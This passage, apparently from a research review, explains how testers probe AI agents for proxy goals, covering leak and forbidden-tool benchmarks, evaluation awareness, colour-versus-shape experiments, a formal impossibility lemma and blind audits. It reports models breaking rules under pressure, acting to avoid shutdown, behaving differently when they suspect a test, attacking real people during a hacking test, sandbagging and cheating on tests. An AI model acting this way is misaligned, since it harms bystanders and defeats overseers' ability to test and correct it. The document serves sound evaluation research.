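To compare the two groups of factors, they measured how much each improved the regression's fit, both alone and when added to the other group. Suppose the six strategic factors alone improve the fit by 60 units, the six non-strategic ones alone by 50, and all twelve together by 100. Adding the strategic factors to the non-strategic ones then improves the fit by 50 (100 minus 50). The strategic share is the average of 60 and 50, divided by 100, or 55%. The actual share was slightly over half on average and between 30% and 70% for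 most models. They excluded six models because the data for those models were inconclusive.

The models differed greatly in how often they misbehaved. In one environment, someone posing as a US Department of Justice official asked for information about a company's espionage. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked it in 77% of 1,846 runs, while GPT-5.2 never did in 2,172. More capable models also seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, but much of this trend came from a single environment, in which a user asked the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to send it in 53% of all runs. It almost never failed when there was no goal conflict, and about three quarters of the runs had one, so it must have failed in roughly 70% of those.

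The transcripts suggest a more innocent explanation for this behaviour than a model pursuing its own goal. The model often asked the user for clarification first, which is a reasonable response to a contentious request. When the researchers excluded the four environments where the behaviour was most open to innocent explanations, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models.

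Almost all of this is evidence of sensitivity to context. The prompt or the surrounding messages supplied the goals, so a model could act on them without having learned a proxy goal in training. The efficacy factor comes closest to a proxy test. If a model suppresses a message to avoid being shut down, it should do so less often when doing so would change nothing. The small effect of efficacy is therefore some evidence that the models were not pursuing particular outcomes. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that they don't know whether the models understood when an action would be futile, and that their descriptions of futility tended to be subtle.

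### Factors that shouldn't matter

The researchers expected models to respond to some "non-strategic" features, such as a warning against misbehaviour. They had only very weak expectations about the filler, the date and the reasoning label, and these three serve as a check on the rest.

If threatening to replace a model doubles the odds of misbehaviour, the model may have a goal of self-preservation, or it may be sensitive to almost any change. A tester who varied only the threat could not distinguish these explanations. If moving the scenario from July 2024 to April 2026 also doubled the odds, the second explanation would be more likely. In the actual results, the date and the label had no such effect, which makes the influence of the goal factors more convincing.

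Adding more irrelevant filler increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's, made almost no difference to Google's and had mixed effects on OpenAI's. Nobody had predicted this pattern, so testing a supposedly irrelevant factor can also reveal an influence the investigators hadn't listed.

The researchers also tried to find out how much their list had missed. For selected models and environments, they ran each set-up 30 times to estimate how much of the variation in behaviour any statistical model of the set-up could explain. A regression that included extra factors specific to each environment explained about half of that explainable variation on average. In many cases the twelve main factors alone explained much less.

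Järviniemi and colleagues also risked choosing environments that favoured their hypothesis. The models hardly ever misbehaved in the first versions, so the team modified the environments until the models did. Suppose testers keep adjusting a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misbehaviour. They may have tuned the scenario to provoke misbehaviour only with the threat in place, or stopped when the model misbehaved by chance. The team reduced this risk by trying their modifications on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors. The environments are still artificial and designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

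### Pressure and tool names

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) varies the pressure on an agent to finish a task. It has 979 scenarios, each with a safe tool and a forbidden one. The instructions say that either tool would complete the task, but they prohibit the second and describe the harm it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, so the agent can finish only by breaking the rule. A program can score each run without a judge by recording whether the agent called the forbidden tool.

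The agent has up to 12 turns to work on the task without pressure. It then receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, with up to 12 more turns after each. There are six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, offers of more power, threats to the agent itself and hints that nobody is watching closely. The table shows how often some of the 12 tested models used the forbidden tool at any point.

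| Model | No pressure | With pressure | With pressure and a harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

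The second column doesn't isolate the effect of pressure, because agents under pressure also had up to 13 times as many turns to break the rule. Suppose GPT-4o had a 4.7% chance of using the forbidden tool at each of the 13 stages, with or without pressure. It would then use the tool at some point in 1 − 0.953^13, or about 46.5%, of scenarios, almost exactly its actual score. The same calculation gives 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, far below its actual 77.8%, but 25% for o3, well above its 10.5%.

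Chances at successive stages are unlikely to be independent, so this doesn't show that pressure had no effect on GPT-4o. More than 90% of its forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message, but a neutral reminder to finish the task might have had a similar effect. A control group that received 12 neutral messages would show how much of the increase came from the pressure itself.

The comparison between tool names is cleaner because only the name changed, for instance from one about forcing extra privileges to one about direct log access. The tool's function and the warning about its consequences stayed the same. The rate for o4-mini almost quadrupled.

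The effect of pressure is a matter of context, but the effect of the name could come from a learned proxy. Dangerous actions usually have dangerous-sounding names, so a model might learn to avoid the names instead of the harm. The model may also be trying to avoid harm but using the name as an unreliable cue to it, a possibility that also arises with the opponent's paddle in Pong. To help separate these explanations, testers could give a harmless tool an alarming name and state clearly that it is safe. A model that avoids alarming names for their own sake should still refuse to use the tool.

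### One sentence, several changes

Changing a sentence in a language-model agent's input can alter the information the agent has, how urgent the situation seems and what the writer appears to want, all at once. These effects are harder to measure than those of moving a coin, which changes its distance from the agent and the obstacles in between.

Some of the changes in *Propensity Inference* illustrate the problem. To make a leak ineffective, one version told the model that people would review external emails before they went out. This also implies oversight, which was supposed to be a separate factor. Sampling the two factors independently doesn't separate them, because the same sentence changes both. The descriptions of goal conflicts and threats also often ran to several paragraphs, while the statements about efficacy were shorter and less prominent. The larger effects of goal conflicts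 and threats might partly reflect how noticeable they were.

Testers can reduce this problem by writing several versions that share little except the feature of interest. Järviniemi and colleagues used eight different goals, ranging from promoting American interests to favouring safety, so the average effect of a goal doesn't depend on a single wording. They also found that slightly rephrasing the user's instructions made almost no difference, but making a security alert sound theatrical had a large effect. When the factor being tested is, for example, a threat, a useful control would be a message of the same length and tone about a threat to something unrelated.

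### When the agent recognises a test

A language model may detect that a scenario looks staged. If it behaves well only in tests, it could pass every scenario its testers build to distinguish the intended goal from a proxy.

Current models often consider whether they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes testing of new models before their release. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's findings, reports that in 96% of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. The figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was in one, or how often the thought changed what it did.

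There is some evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. The newsletter *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25* summarises a 2025 experiment in which researchers edited models' written reasoning. Removing signs that a model had recognised a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. These were older models, but the experiment changed the recognition directly, so it is better evidence of causation than a correlation would be.

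Anthropic used readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity to look for signs that the model recognised it was being tested. A judge found that this recognition had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of recognition.

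When a model recognizes a test, it is also harder to compare conditions within that test. In *Propensity Inference*, the judge found that Claude Opus 4.5 had at least considered the possibility of a test in 30% of the transcripts checked. Goal conflicts and threats raised the odds of such suspicion in the Claude 4.5 models by a factor of up to about two. A sentence that gives the model a motive to misbehave may therefore also make it suspect a test, which could hide part of the motive's effect.

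One response is to make the tests more realistic. AISI has built a tool that simulates the settings in which people use these models. Testers could also vary the realism and check whether a model's choices change as the signs of a test become more obvious.

Bad behaviour can still be harmful when the model believes the situation is simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a test of its hacking skills, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In reconstructions of the incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment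 even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

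## What a passed test shows when the list of proxies may be incomplete

A passed test is evidence against the proxies on the investigators' list, but the agent may have learned one that isn't on it. Experiments on colour and shape show how easily a list can omit the feature the agent relies on.

### Colour, shape and the green channel

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so it seemed to have learned colour rather than shape. They acknowledged that other goals might also explain their agents' behaviour, but they only needed to show that a plausible proxy existed.

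Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, followed this up by training more than 1,000 agents and testing them in over 10 million episodes. They first found a fault in the original test. The game shrinks each picture from 512 pixels wide to 64 before the agent sees it, and in a sample of 100 levels this made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. If the two disappear independently, an agent with no preference that went for whatever it could see would choose the gem in about 65% of trials. The observed 89% is well above that, so the preference was probably real, but the evidence for it was weaker than it looked.

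The researchers then built a simpler version with a 5-by-5 maze, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set each network's starting weights and its training levels. A trained agent crossed an invisible object on about 20% of its trips to the line, so they treated reaching one object first in 80% of runs as a full preference for it.

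Most of the agents again preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line. An agent attracted only to yellow should have ignored both lines.

The likely explanation is that the agents receive each picture as three separate grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either. The table shows what such an agent could detect against a black background.

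| Choice | Agent that uses only the red channel | Agent that uses only the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Both objects | Only the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Only the gem | Both objects |
| Red line or green line | Only the red line | Only the green line |

An agent that can see both objects might choose the line because of its shape. If most of the 100 agents relied on the green channel, this would explain both results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the uneven distribution of colours in the background textures favoured that channel. When they trained new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike. These agents split roughly evenly when given a choice between a red line and a green line.

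The original test could not have revealed this, because the agent would choose the gem whether its goal was "go to yellow things" or "go to things that are bright in the green channel". The second goal was missing from the list because people see yellow as one colour.

The channel explanation is incomplete. It predicts that agents which prefer the green line to the red line will also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), a weaker relationship than the researchers expected. They also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only one channel was useful. In that channel, a yellow line looks exactly like the red line from training, so the agents should have preferred it to a red gem. Instead, the agents split about evenly between the two, and the researchers could not explain why.

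### The same training with a different seed

These results also show that we may learn little about one agent by testing another trained in the same way. Langosco and colleagues found consistent behaviour across several seeds, but testing a few seeds will usually reveal only what most agents do.

To look for rare exceptions, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, then tested each one on 11 pairs of objects. Agent-439 was the only highly capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another agent did worse than random play when the objects were two lines that were each bright in only one channel.

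If one agent in 512 has a particular quirk, someone who trains 100 copies has only an 18% chance of seeing it, and a 95% chance would take about 1,530 copies. The true rate is also very uncertain, because one case among 512 is consistent with rates from about one in 20,000 to one in 90. The researchers searched through 22 measurements per agent, so they were likely to find an agent that was unusual on at least one. But each preference was measured on 1,000 levels, so Agent-439's strong preference is unlikely to be an accident of which levels were in its test.

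With only one agent for each training history, Brown and Young can't tell whether a peculiar preference comes from that history or from the seed.

### Features that never vary, and cues that back each other up

A test can't expose a proxy tied to a feature that never varies, or to one that changes only together with the intended goal. In Cheese on a Dish, for example, a mouse that seeks the dish would pass every time, even if a tester moved the cheese to a thousand new places, as long as the dish moved with the cheese.

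Varying each listed feature separately avoids this problem but can create another. Suppose a tester lists ten features, each with a training value and one alternative. Changing them one at a time takes 11 settings, including the original, while trying every combination takes 2^10, or 1,024.

The shorter plan fails if two cues are redundant, meaning that the agent can use either one. Consider an agent that goes to anything bright in the red channel or the green channel:

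| Line in the test | Red channel | Green channel | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, as in training | Bright | Bright | Goes to the line |
| Green | Dark | Bright | Goes to the line |
| Red | Bright | Dark | Goes to the line |
| Blue | Dark | Dark | Doesn't recognise the line |

A tester who changed one channel at a time would see the agent succeed with both the green line and the red line, and might conclude that it had learned the shape and ignored colour, when it had learned nothing about shape. Agents like this probably exist. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents on black backgrounds and found that many had no strong preference between red and green lines, which they take as a sign that those agents had learned to use both channels.

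Six of the 1,024 possible settings are enough to catch an agent that relies on two redundant cues, because they can include every pair of features in all four combinations. In one setting, all ten features keep their training values. Each feature changes in three of the other five settings, with a different group of three for each feature. There are exactly ten such groups, and any two of them overlap, so every pair of features changes together at least once.

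The drawback is that six features change at a time on average. If the agent fails, the tester has to find out which ones caused the failure, and whether the level had become too strange for the agent to play well. The six settings also don't guarantee that every set of three features will change together at least once, so an agent that relies on three redundant cues could still pass.

Only testing all 1,024 combinations of the ten features is sure to catch an agent that switches goals under just one of them. Such switching is a realistic worry, since Mini and colleagues concluded that their maze network pursued "multiple context-dependent goals". But even the full test can't show whether the agent's goal depends on an eleventh feature that stays the same throughout.

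### What the impossibility lemma proves

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the underlying problem formally. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have exactly the same best policies throughout training. With R for the intended goal, R̃ for the other goal and S for the set of situations used in training, the condition is

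argmax V^R(π; σ) = argmax V^R̃(π; σ) for every σ in S

This is stricter than Abdel Sadek and colleagues' condition for a non-distinguishing level, which requires only that every best policy for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. If cheese (the intended goal) lies on the way to a corner (the proxy), and the episode continues after the mouse eats it, going to the corner is best for both goals. Eating the cheese and stopping there is best only for the cheese goal, so the level is non-distinguishing but not ambiguous in the stricter sense.

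Their Lemma 1 also requires the two goals to diverge substantially, which means that in some new situation every best policy for R̃ does very badly on R. Suppose that training might produce any agent that plays optimally for R in all the training situations. The lemma says that training may then produce an agent that misgeneralises its goal. The proof takes three steps:

1. Imagine an agent that plays optimally for R̃ in every possible situation.
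2. In training, the best policies for R̃ are also the best policies for R. The agent is therefore optimal for R there, so it is one of the agents that training might produce.
3. In the new situation, the agent still plays optimally for R̃, so it does very badly on R.

The same reasoning applies to testing. If S includes the test levels as well as the training levels, testers who accept any agent that plays all of them perfectly may accept this one. More tests help only if they distinguish R from R̃.

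The lemma establishes that training may produce a bad agent, but not how probable that is. Friedl and colleagues define a training method as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Real training methods are much more likely to produce some agents than others. In the white-line experiment, nothing in the training levels favoured the line's shape over its colour, yet only one of 512 capable agents strongly preferred the white gem to the yellow line. If training rarely produces agents that pursue the remaining proxies, a passed test can still be good evidence.

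The lemma shows that perfect behaviour on a limited set of levels can't by itself guarantee that the agent learned the intended goal when a substantially different goal fits equally well. Testing is still useful, because each test that distinguishes between such goals rules some of them out. Testers can also look for evidence beyond the agent's behaviour, for example inside its network.

Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to systems that answer questions. Suppose developers train a system to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer who makes no mistakes on the training examples. The system might learn either to report what is true or to predict what the engineer would say. Code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice would distinguish the two goals, but only a tester who knows about the bug can score the answer. In this case the proxy is already on the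 list, but it is hard to build a distinguishing level that someone can score.

### Levels on which retrained copies disagree

A tester can look for unlisted proxies by training several copies of an agent with different seeds and searching for levels where they behave differently. If all the copies did equally well in training but go to different places in a new level, the training levels probably didn't determine which goal they would pursue there. Unlike a regret search, this search doesn't need a correct reward in the new levels. The choice between a red line and a green line is such a case, and a tester who saw the agents split over it could have gone on to examine the colour channels without suspecting them beforehand.

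*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) uses the same idea to detect ambiguity. Policies with different starting weights perform about equally well on the kinds of input they trained on, but can differ on unfamiliar ones. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that 25 reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers, had similar accuracy on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data. When two models' initial training on general text used different seeds, they disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Comparing copies that share their early training may therefore miss disagreements that fully independent copies would reveal.

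Some disagreement among the copies is noise, because agents often choose their actions partly at random. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) describes a check that pools all the copies' successes and failures on a problem, redistributes them at random among the copies, and repeats this 2,000 times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce.

Suppose five mice each run a maze 16 times and get the cheese in 10 of the 80 runs. If one mouse has 5 of those successes, that is only weak evidence that it is unusually good at this maze. Assigning the 10 successes to runs at random would give some mouse at least 5 about 12% of the time, so a search through many mazes would turn up plenty of such cases. Chance would be a very poor explanation if one mouse had 8 of the 10, since random assignment would give some mouse that many only about once in 12,000 tries.

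Agreement is harder to interpret. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) treats strong disagreement between copies' value estimates as a sign that an environment is unlike those in training. If μ is the average of the estimates and σ² is their variance, then

average squared error = σ² + (μ − true value)²

Comparing the copies measures only σ², the variance between them. Suppose five CoinRun critics all assign a value of 0.9 to standing at the end wall after the agent has missed the coin, when the true value is 0. Their variance is 0, but their average squared error is 0.81.

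The method would therefore miss a proxy that every copy learns. CoinRun might be such a case, because Langosco and colleagues' agents behaved consistently across seeds. Retraining large models is also very expensive, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider experiments like theirs infeasible for the most advanced ones.

### Asking other people to predict the result

Outsiders may think of proxies that the investigators missed. Before publishing their findings about the maze network, Mini and colleagues invited readers to predict how the mouse would behave when the cheese could be anywhere. They had also recorded their own predictions, so that they wouldn't later believe they had expected the results all along.

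Readers were right about the general pattern. Four of them put the probability that the network had a single objective at 10% or less. Several expected the mouse to head for the top right unless it was near the cheese. One predicted that the mouse would be less likely to get the cheese the farther the cheese was from the top-right region, and this distance proved to be the strongest influence in the regressions.

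The readers' predictions were less accurate on the details. One reader expected only the straight-line distance to the cheese to matter, with a sharp drop beyond about five squares. Peli Grietzer, who did the team's statistics, found that the effects of distance were fairly smooth and that the number of steps to the cheese mattered too. Another reader gave a 92% probability that the number of steps between the cheese and the top-right corner would have an influence of its own. That influence didn't hold up in regressions that accounted for other distances.

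The invitation may have limited what readers thought of. Its detailed questions were about distances between the cheese, the decision square and the top right, landmarks the team already had in mind. One reader looked beyond these and suggested that corridors with many connections might attract the mouse. But nobody seems to have predicted that it would sometimes head for the bottom right.

Asking readers to predict a result before they see it takes little effort and can show whether the result was as obvious as it seems afterwards. A commenter suggested that readers state what they would expect if a particular assumption were true and if it were false, which would make a wrong prediction harder to explain away. Agreement among readers is still weak evidence that the list of proxies is complete, because they may all overlook the same one.

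### Blind audits

In a blind audit, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective or behaviour, and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is. Because the first team knows the answer, the audit measures how often a method finds something the second team did not put on its list.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reviews two such audits of language models. In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could identify models that deliberately performed below their abilities, and found that access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough.

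The second study's rules put its auditors closer to the position of someone testing a single finished model. They didn't know which models were underperforming or how the other team had trained them. They couldn't base their case on comparisons between the suspect models, or try to work out which original models those models came from. They could compare the suspect models with one weaker model that they knew was harmless.

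Human auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of an older language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the versions not to confess. One behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The investigator questioned a model, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

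It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which used a second model to write many varied fragments of text for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest type of training to 22.2% for the hardest.

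A tool can reveal a proxy the investigator had missed, as happened with the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. In ordinary conversation with the model being tested, the investigator rarely varied the user's employer. Another tool made the model write the user's messages itself, and the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then knew to vary the employer, and it found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

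A ready-made list of things to look for can also make an investigation less successful. The researchers gave the investigator summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated auditing program, had generated from 106 standard starting instructions. Overall success fell to 30.9%. The investigator's success at finding a tendency to agree with users who were wrong rose from 17 to 41 of 64 runs, but its success at finding a hidden concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. With the summaries, it questioned the models about a third as often, and half of the runs that used the summaries included questions about ideas taken from them, such as self-preservation.

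Evidence about the right feature didn't always lead to the right guess either. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A tool that reads the network's internal activity pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is hard to come up with the right hypothesis from a large space of possibilities, even though checking one is easy.

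Audits like these can help testers decide how much a clean result should reassure them. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden proxy goal, and their method never raises a false alarm. If the method finds 58% of such goals, a clean result lowers the probability to about 10%. If it finds only 22%, the probability is still about 16%.

The benchmark doesn't provide all the numbers needed for this calculation. Each of its models had a planted behaviour, so it doesn't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none. The investigator also knew there was something to find, which someone testing an ordinary model wouldn't know. And the success rates may overstate how often an investigator would find proxies that arise in ordinary training, because deliberately adding one narrow behaviour can leave clearer traces in a network.

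The planted behaviours also came from people's ideas about what might go wrong. An audit can show that one group failed to think of something that another group had thought of, but both groups could miss a proxy like brightness in the green channel. For small agents, testers could have a program choose the planted proxies at random, including combinations of features that nobody would think to name. With training times as short as 40 minutes, they could repeat this hundreds of times and measure how often their usual list omits the planted proxy.
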